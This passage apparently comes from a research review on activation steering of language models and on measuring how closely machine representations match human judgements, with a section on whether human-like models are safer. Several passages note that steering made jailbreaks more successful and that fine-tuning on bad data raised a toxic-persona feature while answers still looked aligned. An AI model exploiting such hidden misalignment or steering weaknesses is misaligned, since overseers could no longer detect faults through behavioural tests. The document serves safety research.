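A developer could also ask the model to behave differently. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They used each method to bring each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

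| Method | What it changes | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that the model reads | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (2-billion model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A small add-on to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction found by gradient descent | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along a direction from contrasting examples | 0.239 |
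| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along the direction of one feature | 0.165 |

An answer with no zero among its three ratings scores at least 1 overall, so the autoencoder's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its answers got a zero on at least one rating. Stronger steering did not solve the problem, because it made every method worse at following the request. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, finds its direction through training.

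The simple methods were much better at reading activations than at changing them. Wu and colleagues used the difference of averages to detect whether a text contained a concept. This method scored 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly better than asking a language model to judge the text.

Jørgensen and Hansen think the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA fine-tuning but remained behind prompting. However, they kept only the features that matched a tag best and seemed likely to affect the output. Their result therefore shows that some features are good controls, but not that a developer can find a control for any concept.

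AxBench also points out that developers train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting a head start. Prompting is less useful when the user's prompt causes the bad behaviour, as in the jailbreak tests, where the user told the model to play a villain. A floor on the model's activations applies whichever instruction the model follows. AxBench did not test steering as a defence against such prompts.

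### Failures and side effects

Steering that works on average can still backfire on individual inputs. In 2024 tests on a Llama and a Qwen model, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant share of inputs, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by cause. In 30% to 90% of them, depending on the test, the model did not represent the concept for that prompt, so the developer had little to amplify.

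Raj asked how far a developer can steer a model without losing more than a set number of percentage points on three tests of ability. The study covered 56 cases, across four models, seven behaviours and two directions. Raj chose the best setting for each case on one set of questions, then tested it unchanged on new ones. With an allowance of 3 points, 55 cases had a usable setting, and 40 of those still worked and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With an allowance of 1 point, 24 cases had a usable setting and 9 of those did both on the new questions, although Raj notes that the small samples may have made this test too strict.

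The chosen settings raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. So the directions are related to the behaviours. But the damage extended beyond the three tests that Raj had protected, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. That figure is rough because Raj used only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

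Raj's main results came from questions with two possible answers, and they did not always carry over to free-form writing. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the models' written answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Sycophancy scores changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 after steering down and 2.77 after steering up. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered, so subtracting this vector to make a model more truthful would have made it slightly less truthful.

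Steering often has side effects, even when it changes the target behaviour as intended. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to steer 67 behaviours in each of three models. They could not reliably steer 15 of them in either Gemma model, or 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering any one of the other behaviours also shifted between 22 and 33 others on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

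Superposition would explain some of the side effects of steering, but the overlap between two directions is symmetric, while their effects on each other can differ. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that clearly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this. Later layers must therefore transform the steering signal in ways that cannot be predicted from the overlap. The best measure of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

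Ong and colleagues also built a model of how a steering change spreads through the layers, using only runs without steering. In 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged, the model correctly predicted whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken another behaviour. A developer could use these predictions to decide what to test, though about a quarter would be wrong.

Ordinary ability tests are poor at detecting the side effects of steering that matter for safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made jailbreaks more successful, while scores on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5%.

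### Traits that nobody has named

These results show that the second step of the argument, that developers cannot control large networks directly, is too strong. Developers can directly strengthen or weaken some traits, in the best case with little measurable harm to the model. But this control is partial, and most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Raj, whose models had 7 to 8 billion weights, warns that larger ones may respond differently.

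The larger gap is traits that nobody is looking for. A developer has to collect flattering answers to compute a vector for flattery, and so must already suspect that the model flatters. Anthropic's automated system can handle many traits but needs a description of each. Sparse autoencoders don't need descriptions, but Jørgensen and Hansen note that the list of features an autoencoder finds isn't guaranteed to be complete. A harmful trait could be missing from the list, or be among millions of features that nobody has examined.

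Wang and colleagues tested part of this problem by ranking the features using only the fine-tuning examples, whereas their original search had used questions already known to bring out the misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most, so someone reading through those 100 might well have noticed them. But Wang and colleagues do not know how to confirm which features cause harm without a test for that harm. They also had a normal copy of the model for comparison and a fault that was easy to recognise, and a developer could not count on either. Audits for deliberately planted goals are a harder test of the same ability.

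So the third step of the argument, that people must judge models indirectly, still partly holds. A broad enough comparison between a model's judgements and people's could reveal a fault that nobody had named beforehand. But it covers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask, and usually only the model's answers to them. When Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into the fine-tuning, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active once 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

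## How similarity to human judgement is measured

A model and a person can each name 90% of a set of pictures correctly and still make entirely different mistakes, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether they work in a similar way. Researchers therefore compare either their mistakes or their internal representations. Comparing mistakes requires only the answers, while comparing representations means looking at which things each system treats as alike.

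### Comparing mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures whether two systems go wrong on the same items. It takes account only of whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed agreement, $p_{obs}$, is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Two accurate systems will agree on most items by chance, so the measure subtracts $p_{exp}$, the agreement expected from unrelated systems with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

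$$p_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}$$

Suppose a person gets 900 of 1,000 images right, a model gets 800 right, and both get the same 60 wrong. Then the person alone gets 40 wrong, the model alone gets 140 wrong, and both get 760 right. Observed agreement is (760 + 60)/1,000 = 0.82. Agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The score is (0.82 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A score of 1 would mean that they get exactly the same images wrong. A score of 0 would mean that their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, which here is 20 images.

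A difference in accuracy limits the score. The person in this example makes only 100 errors, so the two can share at most 100, and the score cannot rise above 0.62. A model that makes no errors scores 0 against any person who makes some. The score is easier to interpret when two systems are equally accurate. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that it then equals the share of results one system would have to copy from the other, producing the rest independently, to reach the same level of agreement.

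Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image networks. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. On 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture, pairs of people averaged 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, averaged 0.066 with people but scored 0.711 with ResNet-50. A score near zero is good evidence that two systems work differently, but a high score is weaker evidence that they work alike, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result.

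Xu and colleagues point out that error consistency ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Their misclassification agreement uses only the items that both systems got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong label. Suppose the person and the model gave the same wrong label to 30 of the 60 images they both missed, so that observed agreement is 0.5. To find chance agreement, take each label, multiply the share of the 60 images to which the person gave it by the share to which the model gave it, and add up the products. If both spread their errors evenly over the same ten labels, the total is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The formula then has the same form as before:

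$$\frac{0.5-0.1}{1-0.1} = 0.44$$

This score depends on 60 images instead of 1,000, so it becomes unreliable when the systems rarely make mistakes. The two measures can also differ widely. Xu and colleagues found pairs of systems with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement. This happened mostly on badly distorted pictures, where both systems often failed but gave different wrong answers.

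Class-level error similarity compares, for each kind of object, which wrong labels two systems use and how often. The systems do not need to see the same images. If a person and a model both usually say "dog" when they misname a bear, they are similar in this respect even if they misname different bears.

To compute the score, researchers count each system's wrong labels for each class, add 0.5 to every count so that classes with few errors don't produce extreme shares, and turn the counts into shares. They then measure the distance between the two systems' shares with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard formula that gives 0 when the shares are identical. They average the distances over all classes, giving more weight to classes with more errors. The score is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and that average, so identical patterns score 1. The method needs only a table of how often each system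 confuses one class with another, so it also works for old experiments where nobody kept the individual answers.

### Comparing representations

Researchers can record every activation in a network, but brain scanners give them only a rough picture of a person's brain activity. They therefore usually infer human representations from judgements of similarity. They can ask people to rate how alike two things are, or to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. They can also use an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one least like the others. Unlike rating, this task doesn't require people to agree on what 7 out of 10 means.

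*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices that other researchers had collected from 5,301 people, who were shown pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. This dataset, called THINGS, later grew to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023).

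A network can do the same task without extra training. Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the network's activations for each pair of pictures. This measure multiplies the two lists of activations number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' magnitudes. The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. The network's score is the share of trials in which it chooses the same picture as the person.

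Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, uses the similarities of all the pairs. Researchers list how similar each pair is for people, make the same list for the model, and correlate the two lists. They often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. Here is an example with three pictures:

| Pair | People's similarity | People's rank | Model's similarity | Model's rank |
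|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |

With $n$ pairs and a difference in rank of $d$ for each pair, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0+1+1)}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

The amount of similarity depends on the measure, even with the same six numbers. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the numbers themselves instead of their ranks, would give 0.80 for this table. In an odd-one-out task, the person and the model would agree completely, because both would leave out the car.

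Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares activations from both systems. For each system, researchers subtract every neuron's average activation across all the items. They then take each pair of items, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the products, which gives a table with one number per pair. If the two tables are $K$ and $L$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

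A CKA score lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if one network's neurons are reordered or all of its activations are doubled. CKA can also compare networks of different sizes, because the size of its tables depends on the number of items, not the number of neurons. To use it with people, however, researchers need brain recordings.

### Whether similar mistakes mean similar representations

Human answers are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings, so it would be convenient if similar mistakes indicated similar representations. Xu and colleagues tested this on four datasets. The first had 14 sets of about 1,000 distorted photographs each, along with people's answers. The second was ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs that are unusually difficult for existing models. The other two were videos of people cooking or doing other kitchen tasks, with about 2,500 and 10,000 test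 clips.

For pairs of models, Xu and colleagues compared the three error measures with CKA and with two measures of how similarly the models spread their confidence over the possible labels. Within a single dataset, models that made similar mistakes usually had similar internals, and most of the correlations were strong or very strong. The correlations were weaker when they pooled scores from different datasets, especially for the distorted photographs. A score of 0.4 on blurred pictures may therefore not mean the same as 0.4 on sketches.

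All of these comparisons between mistakes and internals involved two machines. Two image networks that learned from the same photographs have much more in common than a network and a person, so the link between similar mistakes and similar internals could be weaker for a model and a human. Xu and colleagues say this needs further study. The error measures also missed some differences between models. Error consistency largely missed that Inception, an image network, differed from other networks of its general type, although CKA and misclassification agreement both showed this.

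Xu and colleagues used the distorted photographs to compare the mistakes made by people and models. On average, human-model pairs agreed least, human-human pairs agreed more, and model-model pairs agreed most. This pattern was less clear for misclassification agreement than for error consistency and class-level error similarity. They suspect that guessing was the reason, because some images were so distorted that people could see almost nothing in them.

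Differences in accuracy could explain part of this pattern, since two people are usually closer in accuracy than a person and a model, and closer accuracies allow higher error consistency. But Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks and still found that people agreed more with one another than with the models.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest score a model can get, given that people disagree with one another. For THINGS, researchers asked 25 people to pick the odd one out in each of 1,000 sets of three pictures. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 15 of the 25 people choose the knife, a model can match at most 60% of them. Across all the sets, the ceiling was 67.22%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and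 the ceiling.

For rank correlations, researchers usually calculate two bounds, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) describes. For the upper bound, they average everybody's rankings and measure how well this average predicts each person's answers. This bound is slightly too high because each person's own answers are part of the average. For the lower bound, they leave the person whose answers they are predicting out of the average.

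The upper bound can be much too high when answers are noisy. According to *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), it approaches $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ people, or 0.25 for 16 people, even if their data are pure noise. That study therefore compares models with the lower bound. Its best model reached 51% of that bound when compared with people's brain activity, but explained only 21% of the reliable variation in how similar that activity was between scenes.

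Researchers can also correct the correlation itself for noise. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) gives a formula that uses split halves: researchers divide the data at random into two halves and check how well the halves agree. If $r_{mh}$ is the correlation between model and people, and $r_{mm}$ and $r_{hh}$ are the correlations between the two halves of the model's data and of the people's data, the corrected value is

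$$\frac{r_{mh}}{\sqrt{r_{mm}\,r_{hh}}}$$

Suppose the raw correlation is 0.4, the model is perfectly consistent, and the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.64. The corrected value is 0.4/√0.64 = 0.5. Dividing by 0.64 without taking the square root would wrongly put the model at 62.5% of the ceiling.

Estimates of the ceiling can also be too low, which makes a model look closer to people than it is. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that the usual methods for brain recordings underestimate the ceiling in various settings.

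For measures of error, the ceiling is the average score when two people are compared with each other. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted photographs by how difficult people found them, leaving out those that people recognised no better than chance. They then divided each model's score by the ceiling. No model came near the ceiling, but models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like.

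The ranking of the other models depended on how distorted the pictures were. When the distortion was mild, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were more human-like than vision transformers, which divide it into patches. When the distortion was severe, the transformers were more human-like. A developer who tested only clear or slightly blurred pictures would therefore have picked the less human-like type of network for severely distorted ones.

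### Training choices and larger models

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's similarity to people depended mostly on its training data and loss, and hardly at all on its size or design. Networks of the same design scored quite differently on the odd-one-out task when trained with different losses, while different designs trained with the same loss scored about the same. Training on pictures paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections of pictures, made networks more human-like. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects, was almost unrelated to odd-one-out scores, with a correlation of 0.099.

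The researchers also increased the similarity after training by using people's choices to learn a linear transformation, which recombines a network's activations without changing its weights. This brought the network closer to people on two other sets of human judgements and on THINGS pictures that had not been used to learn the transformation. Networks represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people poorly on sport and royalty.

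Newer studies partly support the finding about size. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared 77 open-weight language models with people's odd-one-out choices. The width of certain layers predicted similarity better than the total number of weights or the amount of training text. Width is part of a model's size, so the result does not mean size is irrelevant.

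*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones. In one task, the models named objects from their black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four had an error consistency with people as high as people had with one another. All four were closed models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. The other 30 typically reached 78% of the human-to-human level.

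As a group, the closed models were also better than the smaller open ones at picking the odd one out among objects or colours. But companies do not disclose their models' sizes, so this study cannot separate the effects of size and training. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the closed models, beat every image-only network in both odd-one-out tasks, and models from the same company often differed widely. Athreya and Malladi conclude that some frontier training methods produce both high accuracy and human-like errors, while many produce only high accuracy.

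The four top scores are uncertain because the test had only 80 silhouettes. The models' rankings also changed from task to task, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. A model that groups silhouettes as people do may therefore group colours quite differently from people.

### Disputes over the measures

In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a case where two measures give opposite results. One system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression, which tests how well one system's activations predict the other's, would rate them as identical because both contain the same information. RSA would rate them as very different because most neurons in one system carry a different signal from most neurons in the other. They also warn that researchers calculate CKA in several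 ways, and that the choice can greatly change the score.

The measures often agree on large differences. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between RSA and CKA scores across brain regions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, CKA and Procrustes to 27 representations. Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining difference. All three measures produced a similar overall ranking, but much of this agreement came from the large gap between trained models and simple controls that had learned nothing. Without the controls, the measures disagreed substantially about which models were most similar to the reference.

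*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for some of these disagreements. A CKA score close to 1 guarantees a close match under Procrustes and regression too, but two systems can match closely under regression and still have a low CKA score. A developer who reports high similarity from regression alone might therefore find less similarity with a stricter measure.

RSA can also detect differences that a direct comparison of ratings misses. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), language models' ratings of sentences matched people's fairly well when researchers compared them directly, but much less closely when they used RSA to compare how the ratings related the sentences to one another. For sarcastic sentences, the RSA correlation between people and a Llama model was 0.007.

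Even researchers who agree on a measure may have too little data to rank models with it. Klein and colleagues simulated error consistency with 400 images and found that the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in the earlier comparison of 52 networks. When they reexamined Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain and human behaviour, one model was clearly the most consistent with people's errors, but any other model in the top ten could have been second. They recommend testing each person or model on at least 1,000 images, difficult enough that accuracy is around 75%.

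## The case that models which judge like people are safer

Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner scolds it. The owner wants the robot to learn that it shouldn't steal bicycles or hurt anyone either, without having to catch it doing each of these things first. Whether the robot learns this from one scolding depends on which acts it represents as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) use a similar example in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* to explain why a machine's representations matter.

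People group stealing candy with other thefts, but a robot might group it with buying and eating candy because the descriptions share a word. If scolded for stealing candy, that robot might avoid candy altogether and still steal a bicycle. If a model groups acts roughly as people do, a prohibition should cover roughly the same acts that people would take it to cover.

Every model makes mistakes, but those of a model that judges like people are easier to plan for, because people have long experience of human mistakes. A robot's owner can foresee that it might take a neighbour's bicycle after mistaking it for the family's own, but nobody would think to guard against a robot that takes every object whose name has seven letters. Wynn and colleagues add that people have more reason to trust a system with human-like representations because they can better understand what it has learned.

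Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compare a machine with a sixteenth-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The alchemist knows the materials well but would probably draw the wrong lessons, because the two sort substances so differently. A model that sorts things differently from people could likewise draw the wrong lessons when a person corrects its behaviour.

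### Predicting the value of a new act

Wynn and colleagues turn the argument about prohibitions into a formula. A learner knows the moral scores of two acts, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and has to guess the score of a new one. It uses Gaussian process regression, a standard method of predicting from similar cases, in which the guess is a weighted sum of the known scores. The weights depend only on three similarities:

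- $v$ is the similarity of each known act to itself.
- $p$ is the similarity of the two known acts to each other.
- $c$ is the similarity of the new act to each known act.

Because the new act is equally similar to both known acts, they get the same weight, $w$. The method chooses $w$ so that the weighted mixture of the two known acts is as similar to each of them as the new act is:

$$vw + pw = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{c}{v+p}$$

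Multiplying both scores by this weight and adding them up gives

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{c\,(y_0 + y_1)}{v + p}$$

The $p$ in the denominator makes sense because two nearly identical known acts teach the learner much the same thing, so each should count for less.

Suppose stealing a bicycle scores −2, stealing candy scores −1, and the new act is taking a parcel from a doorstep, with $v = 1$ and $p = 0.5$. A learner with $c = 0.8$ treats the new act as very similar to the other thefts and predicts 0.8 × (−3)/1.5 = −1.6. A learner with $c = 0.4$ predicts only −0.8. If the only alternative is an act that both learners correctly score at −1.2, the learner with $c = 0.8$ leaves the parcel alone and the learner with $c = 0.4$ takes it.

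Misjudging $p$ causes a smaller error than misjudging $c$. If a learner has the right $c$ of 0.8 but puts $p$ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, it predicts about −2.2, which is off by 0.6. The same error of 0.4 in $c$ put the prediction off by 0.8. Wynn and colleagues show that this holds more generally under their simplifying assumptions. This makes models harder to test, because $c$ links acts that people have already judged to acts they haven't, and a developer usually doesn't know in advance what the new acts will be.

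The derivation assumes that the new act is equally similar to both known acts, and the version for many acts makes a comparable assumption. The derivation also measures error against what the teacher would predict from the same two scores, not against how bad the new act really is. If the teacher's own $c$ were 0.4, the learner with 0.8 would be the one in error. The formula therefore supports the claim that a human-like learner extends a prohibition as a person would, but not that the person would be right.

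### Fifty actions, ten at a time

Wynn and colleagues first tested the formula in a simulation with 50 imaginary actions, each with a moral score between −3 and 3. In each round, a learner chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received that action's score, plus some noise. It relied on a ready-made table of how similar each pair of actions was. The researchers varied the table's accuracy by replacing anywhere from none to all of the scores used to build it with random ones.

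In more than 2,300 experiments with three kinds of learner, the learners scored lower on average and took more bad actions as the table of representations became more corrupted. Below a certain level of similarity, they did worse than a standard method that used no table.

Since the researchers changed only the table, the simulation does show that the table caused the differences in performance. But they had computed the correct table directly from the moral scores. It is therefore unsurprising that a learner with perfect similarity did well, because it started with something close to the answers.

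The experiment with human data avoids this problem. It used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another. Wynn and colleagues took similarity tables from 16 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and from four of OpenAI's GPT models. They gave each table in turn to the same simple learner.

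The learner practised on only 25 of the actions, over 1,000 rounds, choosing from ten actions in each round. The researchers counted a choice as harmful if people had scored the action below 50. They then stopped the learning and had the learner choose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried. They repeated this 100 times for each model.

When a model's table was more like people's, the learner scored higher on average and made fewer harmful choices, both during practice and with the new actions. Similarities between practised and new actions mattered more than similarities among the practised ones, as the formula predicts. The researchers also repeated the experiment with ten ratings, including honesty and fairness. A human-like table helped with new actions for all of them except how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it.

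This evidence is partly causal. The learner, the actions and the rewards stayed the same, so the tables must have produced the differences in behaviour. But the tables came from 20 existing models, and the ones that most resembled people's may have been better in other ways too. A control experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. When Wynn and colleagues replaced the moral scores with the number of characters in each description, the human similarity table was no longer the best. Human-like representations seem to help with learning what people value, but not necessarily with other tasks.

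"Safety" in this experiment means making few harmful choices while learning. The learner's only aim was to earn high scores from human ratings, so every harmful choice was a mistake in pursuing that aim. The experiment could not have produced a model that knew what people would forbid but had some other aim. Wynn and colleagues call representational similarity helpful but not sufficient, and they warn against using their dataset to determine whether models are safe or moral. Their raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States.

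### The U-shaped curve

If human-like representations help a learner with unfamiliar actions, they might also help image networks with unfamiliar pictures. Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied this question using information theory. They imagined a teacher who can see a new object and a student who cannot. The teacher describes the object by saying which of two familiar objects it is closer to, then repeats this with other pairs. Each answer lets the student rule out some of the places where the object might belong.

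When the student's representations differ from the teacher's, some of the answers are wrong from the student's point of view. If this happens for a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the exchange works like a faulty telegraph line that flips some of the signals, and each answer conveys this much information, in bits:

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With no wrong answers, $C$ is 1. If 10% are wrong, $C$ is 0.53 and the student needs almost twice as many answers to learn the same thing. If 30% are wrong, $C$ is 0.12 and the student needs more than eight times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. Above 50%, $C$ rises again, reaching 0.53 when 90% are wrong, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. So the theory predicts a U-shaped curve, in which students very similar or very dissimilar to the teacher learn from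 few examples and those in the middle learn badly.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image networks that had all learned from ImageNet. They measured each network's similarity to people with more than 425,000 judgements from about 1,200 participants. Then they checked how well the networks learned new categories from between 1 and 80 examples each, and how well they coped with three sets of unusual pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of three groups of five networks on these pictures, grouped by how well their similarities correlated with people's:

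| Pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool networks (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-like networks did best on every set, but the least human-like ones clearly beat those in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people may be sufficient for this kind of robustness without being necessary. A safety check works best if safe models nearly always pass, but a developer who rejected every network below a high similarity threshold would discard both the middle group and the least human-like group, which was three times as accurate as the middle group on the difficult photographs.

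Comparing groups of five from the extremes of the 491 networks also makes the effect look stronger than it is. Across all the networks, Sucholutsky and Griffiths correlated accuracy on the unusual pictures with the square of each network's distance from average similarity, which is large at both ends of the U. After they controlled for accuracy on ordinary pictures, the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.24, so even the highest accounts for only about 6% of the variation between networks. The figure was about 20% for learning from a single example, a respectable share given how much else differs between networks.

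The link also varied with the type of image. It was weaker for grey images of clothing than for colour photographs of objects, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images used to measure similarity. To rely on the check, a developer would have to measure similarity on the kind of input the model will receive in use, which is by definition hard to do for out-of-distribution inputs.

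All of these results are correlations, because nobody made a network more or less human-like and then observed what happened. The left side of the U could be due to training rather than reversed answers, since the BEiT networks, a family with its own pre-training method, all had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also warn that raising a network's similarity from low to medium can harm it. They may be right, but comparing different networks can't establish what would happen to a single one.

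### Making image networks more human-like

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the representations of several image networks and tested the networks again. They suspected that networks group close relatives well, such as breeds of dog, but miss broader groups. A person puts a dog and a fish together as animals even though they look very different.

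Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers first built a teacher model to imitate them. They fitted a linear transformation of a large image model's activations to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices in the THINGS dataset, including how divided people were. The teacher matched 61.7% of the choices, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

The teacher then sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters. The researchers drew sets of three pictures, often with two from related groups, and had the teacher give the probability that each was the odd one out. This supplied as many simulated judgements as they wanted. Finally they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to produce the same probabilities. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $q_i$ is the teacher's probability for picture $i$ and $s_i$ is the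 student's, it is

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{s_i}$$

If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.20. The loss falls to zero when the two agree exactly. The student learns the probabilities and not only the winning picture, so it also learns which choices people find hard.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from people at several levels of detail. For comparisons between broad categories, the original networks agreed with people's majority choice between 36% and 57% of the time. After fine-tuning, they all agreed with it between 66% and 69% of the time. They could exceed the 62% agreement among individual people because a majority choice is less erratic than one person's.

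Fine-tuning changed the representations as the researchers had hoped. Before it, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Given a lizard as its only example of an animal, the network would then be much more likely to extend the category correctly.

The fine-tuned networks also did better at ordinary tasks. Given one labelled example per category, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They improved on all four tests that used different subtypes of each category from those in training. Their accuracy on the ImageNet-A photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, comparable to the gains from methods designed specifically for robustness.

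These results are causal, because the researchers tested the same networks before and after the change. How much of the gain came from the human judgements is less clear, because the students were also copying a large and capable model. *BIRD* reports that copying the structure of another network's representations can make an image network more robust, even when the teacher is 25 times smaller than the student. Those teachers were chosen for robustness or safety, so copying good structure may help whether or not that structure is human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned network and a comparison network disagreed, people sided with the fine-tuned one. This confirms that the fine-tuned network was more human-like, but not that being more human-like made it more robust.

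One finding bears on the claim that human-like errors are easier to foresee. The researchers treated slower answers from people as a sign of greater uncertainty. For broad categories, the original networks' uncertainty was barely related to people's response times, with correlations of at most 0.18, but after fine-tuning the correlations were about 0.5. Users can anticipate where a network will be uncertain if it is uncertain in the same cases where people hesitate. However, a correlation of 0.5 still leaves many cases where the network is confident and people are not, and the study did not test whether anyone could predict the networks' errors.

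As in the 2023 study, the outcome was whether networks sorted or named pictures correctly. Such accuracy matters for the safety of a self-driving car, but a network that names pictures has no plans that could differ from its developers'.

### Moral categories in language models

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, come closest to testing safety in the systems that people worry about. They start from prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people organise a concept around central cases and judge other cases by how typical they are. Mugging someone is a central case of theft, and keeping a wallet found in the street is a less typical one. Li and colleagues think this is why people easily recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise, while a language model may not.

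A study of 23 language models found that their representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve how typical each case was of its category. Larger models and post-trained models had the same problem.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that models' representations match human moral perceptions well. The two results may be compatible, because this study projected activations onto chosen moral directions. Such directions can exist even if moral differences have little influence on which texts a model represents as most similar overall.

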